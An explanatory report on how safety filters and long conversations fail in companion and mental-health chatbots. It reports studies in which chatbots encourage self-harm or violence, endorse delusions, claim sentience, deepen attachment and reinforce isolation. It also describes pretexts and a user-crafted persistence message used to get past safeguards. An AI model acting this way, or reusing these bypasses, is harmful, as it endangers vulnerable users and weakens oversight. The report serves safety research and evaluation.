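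The area under the precision-recall curve summarises a filter's performance by averaging its precision across all levels of recall. A perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives 0.950 for sexual content, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because each also depends on how common the category is in the test data. Still, they suggest that a company can't assume its filter handles self-harm as well as it handles sexual content.

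In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked. This usually happened because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and the company said it was tuning the thresholds.

Lowering the threshold works only for near misses. If the threshold is 0.5 and a dangerous message scores 0.45, lowering the threshold to 0.4 will catch it. If the message scores 0.05, any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag a lot of ordinary conversation, so the company needs a better classifier. OpenAI didn't publish the scores of the content it missed, so outsiders can't tell how many of these failures a new threshold could have prevented.

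### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous messages may be even rarer in real chat than the one in a thousand in the earlier invented example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

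If 0.05% of messages show such signs, a million messages include 500 with them and 999,500 without. The table shows how a filter would classify these messages at three thresholds. The recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages the filter flags) are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Risks caught | Risks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
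| Low | 95% | 1% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | 100 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 250 | 250 | about 100 | 71% |

At the low threshold, the filter catches nearly everyone, but about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. For even half of its alarms to be correct at 95% recall, it could wrongly flag no more than one in about 2,100 harmless messages. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania are rarer still, appearing in 0.01% of messages. At the recall and false-alarm rate in the first row, fewer than 1% of alarms for these signs would be correct.

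The prevalence figures are uncertain. OpenAI notes that such conversations are hard to detect and small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. The figures are also for a general assistant. People may confide in a companion chatbot more often, but there seems to be no comparable public figure for companion apps.

The same filter would have much higher precision on a service where more users are in distress. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied Supportiv, where people with similar problems talk in small groups with a human moderator. The researchers work or used to work for the company. Suicidal thoughts came up in 3.19% of its chats. If a filter judged each chat once, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 76% of its alarms would be real. A filter's reported precision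 is therefore of little use unless the company also reports how common the danger was in the test data.

Developers can reduce false alarms by using two filters in a row. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast classifier with high recall scores the user's text, and a slower language model then checks only the messages the classifier flagged. In the first row of the table, the second filter would receive 10,470 messages, of which 475 are real risks. If it kept 95% of the real risks and discarded 95% of the other messages, 451 real risks and about 500 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 4.5% to about 47%, while overall recall would fall to about 90%. This calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the same phrase misleads both, the improvement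 will be smaller.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. An unnecessary helpline banner may be only a small annoyance, but ending the conversation can do real damage. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that cutting off a user in a crisis may amount to abandonment and be a harm in itself.

Filters also wrongly flag some people who are using the chatbot well. In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Sword Health who developed a filter for mental-health conversations report that general-purpose safeguards often fail to distinguish a therapeutic disclosure from a real crisis. Someone describing how they felt during a suicidal period five years ago may use much the same words as someone who is suicidal now.

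Experts don't always agree on the difference either. Sword Health had clinical experts label each turn of its test conversations with the earlier turns in view. They disagreed on 5.6% of the turns, which is more than the 3.7% that a majority labelled unsafe. They were unanimous on the other 94.4%, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every turn is obviously harmless. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Any recall figure measured against such labels is therefore uncertain too.

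### A filter built for psychiatric crises

A filter that specialises in mental health should handle it better than a general-purpose filter, which covers everything from hate speech to weapons. Nelson, Wong and colleagues built a specialised filter at Verily, a health technology company, and tested it in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026). The filter is a language model with detailed clinical instructions. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then assigns any crisis to one or more types, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, abuse and neglect.

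The main test used 1,800 messages written by language models and labelled by two clinicians. Half showed a crisis. The Verily filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation model raised only 1 false alarm but missed 523 crisis messages, more than half. A guard model from NVIDIA missed 217 and raised 220 false alarms.

Much of the large gap between the OpenAI and Verily filters in the first test probably comes from what each policy covers. OpenAI's policy has no category for neglect or psychosis, so its filter was unlikely to catch some of the messages in that test. The gap was smaller on a second set of 794 messages, all chosen for their relation to suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI's filter had 88% recall and Verily's had 98%.

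The first test was also easy because about 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger directly. The harmless half consisted of questions about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which hardly resemble a crisis. On the second set, Verily's false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.05%, about 6% of alarms would be real at the lower rate and about 0.3% at the higher rate.

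Nelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from projections in which they assume that 2% of messages show a crisis. They recommend the filter as a screening tool whose alarms a person checks. They also acknowledge that the main test used only simulated, standalone messages, and that guardrails tend to fail more often in longer conversations. All but one of them work for Verily and own shares in it, including both clinicians who labelled the main test. The result is good evidence that a specialised filter can recognise plainly worded crises that a general one misses, but weak evidence about companion apps, where people may express a crisis less plainly over months of conversation.

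### Indirect and coded distress

People often reveal suicidal feelings without mentioning death. Saltz and Leibowicz point to two themes from clinical research: feeling like a burden on others and feeling that one doesn't belong anywhere. Both also come up constantly in the conversations of lonely people who are in no danger, and lonely people are a large part of a companion app's market. A filter that flagged every such remark would be useless, so most have to pass.

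Filters score lower on indirect wording. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source filter from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The filter's precision and recall were almost perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 89% on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that people wrote by hand. That's still a good result, but such tests can include only the codes their writers have thought of.

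Some users invent their own codes. One Ash user explained to the chatbot a private system of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and different levels of risk. When the user later sent only the symbols, the filter did not flag them. No list of slang could have helped, because the code existed only in that conversation. Ash's conversational model, which had processed the explanation, recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources.

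Stamatis and colleagues also provide a rare measurement from real use. From 20,000 random Ash sessions, an LLM judge picked out 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The filter had caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 catches were correct, the filter's recall within this group was only about 85%, and sessions that the judge overlooked could bring it lower. The conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions that the filter missed, so it largely made up for the filter's errors. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI. Ash's model is also specially trained to handle such disclosures, and a companion model with weaker safety training might have offered resources in fewer of those sessions.

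Safety systems can miss explicit statements too. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, triggered its crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm. It's hard to know from outside whether a filter or the model itself failed to trigger the alerts.

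### Fiction and role play

People use character platforms largely for fiction, which often involves threats, drugs and death. A filter that scores words alone would interrupt ordinary murder mysteries. The company can raise the filter's threshold for role play or instruct a guard model to allow it, but the filter will then also allow messages in which users talk about themselves through a character.

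Some people deliberately use role play to get answers from a chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz mention the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described doing this while he was actively suicidal. Others may find it easier to express their feelings through a character. Both groups could write the same text as a novelist with no personal stake in it.

Even a transparent pretext can make a model more likely to give a harmful reply. In one of the benchmarks that Stamatis and colleagues repeated, adding a short, innocent-sounding purpose to requests about self-harm raised Ash's rate of harmful replies from 0.4% to 10%. This test bypassed Ash's filter and measured only the model, but a filter has the same weakness if it treats a stated purpose as evidence of good intent.

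The policy has to define which parts of a story count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues' definitions, which later researchers have reused, treat acted-out violence as physical aggression, so a filter that applied them literally would flag a sword fight in a fantasy adventure. Exempting all fiction would prevent this, but would also exempt a character who encourages the user to hurt themselves "in the story". A workable rule probably has to depend on whether the events could carry over into the user's own life, which is often impossible to determine from one message.

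### The same words from different users

Suppose two people ask a companion chatbot, in the same words, how to get through a day on very little food. One is preparing for a religious fast, and the other left hospital last month after treatment for anorexia. A filter that receives only the message must give both the same score. A better threshold or classifier cannot tell them apart unless the filter also receives more information.

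According to Saltz and Leibowicz, earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A companion app may have stored some of it, but giving old messages to the filter raises questions of cost and privacy. The guardrail would also have to be designed to add up weak signals over weeks.

Some information about the user is easier for a filter to take into account. OpenAI applies stronger blocking for minors and for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. But age is a crude substitute for medical history, and age-based blocking would not help an adult with anorexia.

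Even with a complete history, a filter couldn't reliably predict who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. It is reasonable to design a filter to recognise that someone needs support now, but a threshold meant to predict who will die would fail however much data the filter received.

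### Harms missing from the policy

A filter can also work as designed and miss a harm that its designers didn't include. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. The user sounds happy and expresses no wish to be hurt. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger because its first protections concentrated on acute self-harm.

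Specialists overlook categories too. *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of how language models handle mental-health crises, started with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violent thoughts and anxiety crises. Its expert panel then noticed that the list had no category for people describing risky behaviour, and added one. A filter already deployed with the first list would have had no score for the sleepless driver.

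General policies usually have no category for relational harm, which is their largest omission for companion chatbots. Researchers have tested whether adding rules about it to the policy solves the problem.

### Training a filter on relational harm

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave several filters a policy with the 13 companion harms defined by Zhang and colleagues. Four of the 13 are relational: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Each filter received a conversation ending with a chatbot's reply and had to decide whether the reply was safe and, if not, which harm it showed. The task covers only the chatbot's behaviour, so it doesn't measure whether a filter can tell that a user is at risk.

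The researchers also trained their own filter, CompanionGuard, on conversations from CompanionEval, a benchmark in which simulated users pressure chatbots playing companions. For each conversation that went wrong, they found the first harmful reply. They labelled the conversation up to and including that reply unsafe, and the conversation up to the chatbot's previous reply safe. The two examples differ by a single turn, so the filter learns where the harm begins. Otherwise it could learn that any tense conversation is unsafe. A version trained on full conversations wrongly flagged 46% of the safe test examples, compared with 27% for CompanionGuard.

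One content filter is a version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, trained further on 16,846 examples. The training took about half an hour on eight processors. Another 857 examples, 528 of them unsafe, were kept for testing.

The researchers' main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. A filter with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%. The researchers calculated F1 separately for each of the 13 harms and for "safe", then averaged the 14 results to get macro-F1. Every category counts equally, however rare, so a filter can't score well by recognising only the common harms.

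The table gives the results in percent, with every system using the companion policy. The relational column is the average F1 for the four relational harms. The last column measures only whether the system recognised unsafe replies, regardless of the type of harm.

| System | Relational harms | Macro-F1 | Safe or unsafe (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 56.17 | 68.31 | 77.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.26 | 57.21 | 78.33 |
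| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.39 | 55.87 | 78.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.12 | 51.43 | 73.46 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 8.60 | 37.36 | 58.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 20.20 | 26.41 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 5.24 | 43.66 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese developer Qwen, correctly identified no cases of any of the four relational harms, even with the definitions in the prompt. Both were worse at separating safe from unsafe replies with the companion policy than with their original policies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B improved with the companion policy, but it identified no cases of disregard or manipulation. So adding a paragraph about manipulation to a guard model's policy may not provide any protection.

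Training helped much more than rewriting the policy, raising Llama Guard 3's macro-F1 from 20.20 to 68.31. CompanionGuard's F1 was 78 for control and 76 for infidelity, but 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard. Disregard was the most common relational harm in the Replika excerpts, and it may be the hardest to define because the fault is often something the reply leaves out.

The training also made the filter more likely to flag safe replies. The published scores imply that Llama Guard 3 with the companion policy caught 82 of the 528 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11 of the 329 safe ones, while CompanionGuard caught 390 and wrongly flagged 89. At those rates, if 1% of an app's replies were harmful, fewer than 3% of the replies CompanionGuard flagged would be harmful. Ordinary conversation would probably trigger fewer false alarms than this test did, because the test's safe examples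 came from conversations that were about to become unsafe.

Two of the three general models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were slightly better than CompanionGuard at separating safe from unsafe replies. Those scores deserve little weight because 62% of the test examples were unsafe, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would score 76. CompanionGuard's advantage is in naming the type of harm, which matters if the product should respond differently to a cruel reply than to a false claim.

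The labels came from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5. It agreed closely with human annotators on 390 conversations (chance-corrected agreement of 0.95), but that check covered only whether a whole conversation was safe, not which reply first went wrong. The judge's task was easier than a filter's because it checked each conversation for one specified behaviour. When the same model acted as a filter and had to check for all 13 harms, it matched the safe and unsafe labels only 72% of the time, partly because it wasn't told which harm to look for.

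The test examples also came from the same benchmark as the training examples, with the same kinds of simulated users and the same chatbots. Liao and colleagues therefore tried CompanionGuard on two collections of real companion conversations that users had shared on Reddit. On AICompanionBench, macro-F1 rose from 23.34 for Llama Guard 3 with the companion policy to 41.52 for CompanionGuard. On CompanionHarm, it rose only from 17.34 to 19.11. The scores on CompanionHarm imply that CompanionGuard caught about 133 of 420 harmful conversations and missed roughly two-thirds.

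## Why safe behaviour fails more often in longer conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but might give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens.

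Two years earlier, Microsoft had found that longer sessions with its Bing chatbot were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily capped their length, as Morrin recounts in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026). A cap is tolerable in a search product but harder to accept in a companion chatbot, whose main attraction is that the conversation continues.

OpenAI's explanation implies that the model's later replies are riskier than its earlier ones. But long conversations would contain more failures even if safety training never degraded, because the model writes more replies in them. The two explanations need different remedies, and telling them apart requires data on when in a conversation the failures occur.

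### Failure rates over seven turns

CompanionEval, the benchmark that Liao and colleagues used to train their filter, measures how failures grow over short conversations. It has 1,300 settings, 100 for each of the 13 companion harms. In each one, a language model plays a user with a set background, such as an anxious young nurse who relies on a few close friends. GPT-4o wrote a companion character to suit that user and a two-sentence scenario in which one harmful behaviour could appear, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial. The instructions for the simulated user name this behaviour and tell the user to keep pressing when the chatbot deflects. The chatbot receives only its character card and the conversation.

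The researchers tested ten models in every setting, at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. They generated each length separately, so a three-turn conversation isn't the beginning of a seven-turn one. An LLM judge (a language model used to label the conversations) marked a conversation unsafe if the chatbot showed the target behaviour at least once. The table gives the unsafe-dialogue rate, which is the percentage of conversations marked unsafe.

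| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73 | 8.42 | 10.13 | 9.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72 | 6.93 | 8.44 | 9.86 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00 | 20.14 | 27.44 | 32.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02 | 25.55 | 32.76 | 38.98 |
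| GPT-4o mini | 16.93 | 35.08 | 44.05 | 49.84 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18 | 39.70 | 48.59 | 51.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 |
| Mean | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 |

The mean failure rate nearly triples between one turn and seven, but the choice of model matters more than the length of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna failed less often over seven turns than Qwen3-32B did in a single reply. A short test can also rank models misleadingly. MiniMax-M3 ranked second safest of the ten models in the one-turn test, but over seven turns it failed about twice as often as three models that had done slightly worse in that test.

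A model with a low overall failure rate can still fail often on one topic. Averaged over the four conversation lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the conversations about infidelity, in which a companion might declare love for someone else despite an established romance with the user.

The rates depend heavily on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues tested four models in that role, using a tenth of the settings and three of the chatbots. The unsafe-dialogue rate was 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.13% with GPT-4o mini. They chose Gemini for the main test because it provoked the most failures. The 28% rate therefore reflects sustained pressure from an effective tester and would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary seven-turn conversations become unsafe. The chatbots were also general models with a character card added, without the filters, memory or extra training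 that a companion app might have.

### More chances to fail, or worse replies

Liao and colleagues recorded which reply first went wrong in each seven-turn conversation that became unsafe. Only 16.42% of these conversations failed on the first turn, while 43.56% first failed after the third turn and 15.92% on the sixth or seventh. The researchers reasonably use this to argue for testing over many turns, since a test of the first reply would miss most of these failures.

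The same data can help show whether later replies were riskier. Multiplying each share by the overall rate of 28.14% gives the proportion of all seven-turn conversations that first failed at each point. The paper does not include this calculation, and the results are approximate because they pool ten very different models. The last column gives the chance of failure per turn among conversations that were still safe when the turn began.

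| Turn | Share of unsafe conversations | Share of all conversations, per turn | Chance of a first failure, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The last column rises after the first turn, then falls to half its peak, so replies don't become steadily less safe. Longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to fail, which is enough to explain why the overall rate grows. If every reply has the same chance *p* of being harmful, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *K* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 4.6%, this gives 28% after seven turns. The close match with the measured rate is partly luck, since the chance wasn't constant, but the calculation shows how quickly a small risk accumulates.

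Weaker models and easier settings fail early and drop out of the count, so the later turns contain more of the models that resist pressure well. The falling rate therefore doesn't mean that the models became safer as the conversations went on, and it could hide some worsening. The scenarios also make failures happen earlier, because GPT-4o was instructed to write them so that the harmful behaviour could appear in the chatbot's next reply. A real user may make small talk for weeks before disclosing something dangerous.

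The first-turn figures are also inconsistent. The first reply failed in 9.80% of the one-turn conversations but, by this calculation, in only 4.6% of the seven-turn ones, although the simulated user had the same instructions. Perhaps the judge, with seven replies to choose from, sometimes cited the most blatant failure instead of the earliest. If the true first-turn figure is nearer 9.8%, only about 18% of the seven-turn conversations first failed in the other six turns, or 3% per turn, and there is even less sign that replies get worse as a conversation continues.

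People exchange so many messages with companion chatbots that even a small, constant failure rate is a serious problem. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, however long the conversation gets. Someone who asks an assistant five questions has a 0.5% chance of receiving a harmful reply. Someone who exchanges 20 messages with a companion every evening for two months has about a 70% chance. Starting a fresh conversation each evening would not reduce that risk, because it helps only when old messages make new replies worse.

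A seven-turn test can't show whether that happens over hundreds of turns. Morrin, who researches psychosis at King's College London, notes that harmful spirals often last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while many multi-turn tests stop after about five.

### What people's own chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public analysis of such spirals. The study covers the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority must have been extremely long.

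These were general assistants, but participants often used them much like companions. All 19 expressed romantic or platonic affection for the chatbot, and all treated it as sentient at some point. One participant started out using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

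Affection might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both talk longer and express more affection. Researchers can't tell which from the logs. In either case, the longest conversations seem to be disproportionately intimate, so any decline in safety with length would affect users who are especially likely to trust the chatbot.

Two researchers checked by hand every message in which the language model had detected suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging the user's violent thoughts in a third. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a mix-up of the two figures.

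These percentages come from 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so they can't be generalised to all users. They also combine replies from early and late in the conversations. A failure 400 messages in might be due to the length of the conversation, or to a disclosure that the model would have handled just as badly at the start.

### Replaying the same message with more history

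Researchers can separate the two by keeping the user's message the same and changing only what came before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with transcripts from 18 people in the same collection. The researchers selected stretches of up to 20 messages and had newer models answer each user message, given the original transcript up to that point. They scored each answer but left it out of the transcript, so it could not change the rest of the conversation. In a further test, they added hundreds of earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch.

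With 350 extra messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each score is for a single reply, so the rise can't be explained by longer conversations having more chances to fail. This increase is the best available evidence that a long history makes each reply less safe.

For every 100 extra messages of history, replies with delusional content became about 4 percentage points more common, and replies that emphasised a bond with the user became about 6 points more common. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. Sycophantic replies and replies that actively facilitated harm did not clearly change in frequency. So a long history seems to weaken the model's protective responses more than it makes the model offer dangerous help, and an output filter is unlikely to catch a missing warning.

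Several features of the test could have made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose these transcripts because the original chatbot had behaved harmfully in them. Most of the chatbot messages in the added history came from GPT-4o, and a newer model's replies might have changed the course of the conversation long before the 350th message. Only excerpts with at least 350 messages before them could be tested with that much history, so the two percentages may not be based on exactly the same cases. In earlier validation, the LLM judge's labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well, with an accuracy of 78%.

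Still, some companion users may have conversations much like those in the tests. When an app replaces its underlying model but keeps the chat history, the new model continues from replies it would not have written.

Developers can reduce the effect. In October 2025 OpenAI published a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm. Morrin reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version remained more stable. But stability over 40 turns does not guarantee stability over several hundred messages. GPT-5.4, a later model, still produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often as Moore and colleagues lengthened the conversation histories in *DelusionEval*.

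Models also get worse outside mental health. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse at ordinary tasks over several turns than in one. The same cause may make them worse at noticing that someone needs help, though the analysis doesn't establish that link.

### Fading instructions

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the decline, but the studies below measured them in general models or assistants, so we can only extrapolate how strong they are in companion apps. The closest to a direct test is Hengesbach and Winters' set of long conversations on Character.AI, in which two characters grew less cautious about stopping medication. Their tester kept returning to the subject, so those conversations fit either explanation.

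One mechanism is that the instructions at the start of the prompt can lose influence as the conversation grows. When a language model chooses its next word, it gives more weight to some parts of the earlier text than to others, a process called attention. The weights add up to 100%, so each new message can reduce the share left for the opening instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who found that models followed a persona in the system prompt noticeably less closely within a few turns, and attributed this to "attention decay". A model can give a short instruction far more weight than its length would suggest, so the loss isn't proportional to the length of the conversation.

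Models also have trouble using everything in a long prompt, a problem engineers call context rot. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes a 2023 Stanford paper in which models were poor at recalling facts from the middle of a conversation. It also reports that in May 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, found leading models up to 30 times more likely to miss a subtly dangerous action when it came towards the end of a long interaction. A companion chatbot could similarly miss a user's disclosure among hundreds of messages about work and television.

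Attention decay can explain why a model neglects a written rule such as "always offer a helpline". It doesn't fully explain OpenAI's example, because OpenAI trains the model to refer users to a hotline. Training changes the model itself, rather than adding text that gets further away as the conversation grows. In a companion app, the character card also sits near the start of the prompt, so attention decay could weaken a possessive or reckless character along with the safety rules. It is unclear which would fade faster.

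### Continuing its own pattern

A language model continues text, and in a long conversation it has written much of that text itself. If the character has agreed for a month that the user's colleagues are spying on them, agreeing again is a more natural continuation than suddenly objecting. Training that rewards agreement can strengthen this tendency.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 19 users, which appear to be largely the same as those in the chat-log study. They labelled every message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages, from the user or the chatbot, would be delusional too.

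A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but the effect halved in less than one reply. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages lasted longer, taking about 2.5 replies to halve. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences the researchers measured. On average, its earlier replies roughly tripled the odds that its next reply would be delusional.

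The influence of a single delusional message has a half-life of 2.5 replies, so only about a sixteenth of it remains after ten replies. A spiral that lasts for weeks therefore needs new delusional messages to sustain it. The chatbot supplied many of these, endorsing delusions in 28.6% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

Some messages predict others in the model, but this does not show that they cause them. Two consecutive replies may both be delusional because the conversation is still on the same topic. Also, 19 people are too few to say much about differences between users. But if the effect is real, one harmful reply makes the next more likely, and failures will tend to come in runs. The CompanionEval figures could not show such runs because they count only the first failure in each conversation.

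Self-influence probably isn't the whole explanation for the decline with length. Moore and colleagues still found the decline in *DelusionEval* when they calculated the effect of every 100 extra messages and took into account how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Safety training mostly teaches a model to behave as one character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis*, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined what happens inside a model when it leaves that role by comparing its internal activity as the assistant with its activity as 275 other characters. The researchers found that one direction in this activity corresponds to how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. Anthropic describes the assistant end of this direction as closely associated with helpful, professional human archetypes.

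The researchers then had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience, both of which are ordinary in conversations with a companion chatbot.

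In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the request, though the correlation was moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Companion apps deliberately move the model away from the assistant from the first message, and this result suggests that the temperament described on the character card can make that more or less dangerous.

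In staged conversations, drift led to some of the behaviours that families and users have reported from companion chatbots. Llama began cautiously with a user who was becoming attached to it, later claimed a special relationship, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who intended never to speak to anyone else. The researchers replayed both conversations while limiting how far each model's internal activity could move from the assistant end. Given the same user messages, both models encouraged contact with other people. This is fairly strong evidence that the drift contributed to the harm, at least in these two conversations.

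The drift can reverse. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its earlier position. In another staged conversation, Qwen played an insider trader and gave unethical information. After several practical questions it had returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. So an emotional conversation may become less safe more because the user keeps sending emotional messages than because it is long, though long companion chats are likely to contain many such messages.

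*Lost in Delusion* (2026) also found that the subject of a conversation affects whether a model intervenes. When a user's distress was part of a delusional story, smaller open models often failed to respond safely, although they could recognise the distress when asked about it directly. While the distress was still mild, a delusional context made the tested models as a group somewhat more likely to intervene, but it reduced intervention as the user's condition became more serious. Testers who stopped early could therefore have concluded that these models handle delusions well.

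All three models in the drift study are fairly small by current standards, and language models played most of the users. Larger models, or models trained specifically for role play, could drift either more or less than these did.

### What the product forgets

Safe behaviour can also fail because the product has to drop old messages once a conversation exceeds the context window. If the user mentioned a past overdose in one of those messages, the model will respond to new messages as though the overdose had never happened.

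Some providers replace older messages with an automatic summary instead of dropping them, a technique called compaction. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, told Straight Arrow News that it is uncertain which facts such a summary keeps. She added that it could include odd behaviour from the conversation, especially in notes about how the user likes to be treated. A companion's summary might record the user's pet name and the character's devotion to them, because both come up often, but omit a warning sign that came up once. The model would then continue to be affectionate without the information that called for caution. This failure is plausible, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often it occurs in companion apps.

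Dropping old messages can also make a model safer. Models in *DelusionEval* behaved better with less history, so an app that shortens the history may remove a pattern of harmful replies. This can interrupt a shared delusion, but it can also erase a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. A company can't reliably remove the delusion and keep the disclosure just by adjusting the length of the context window, so it would have to store the disclosure separately. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

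Some users also undo the reset themselves by carrying the personality that developed in one conversation into the next. In the chat-log study, Moore and colleagues describe a participant who engaged in repeated sexual role play with a chatbot and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The participant pasted the message it wrote into new conversations and kept refining it, and the chatbot eventually claimed that the message had produced "emergent behavior". Other participants devised their own rituals and coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot in each new session.

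## How training for warmth and engagement works against safety

Long conversations can make a chatbot less safe, but some of the risk exists from the first message because companies deliberately make companion chatbots warm and engaging. They do this in three main ways.

The simplest way to give a chatbot a personality is a character card. A company can go further by fine-tuning an existing model on example replies, perhaps thousands of lines in a character's voice. The model can then keep that manner even if the card loses influence.

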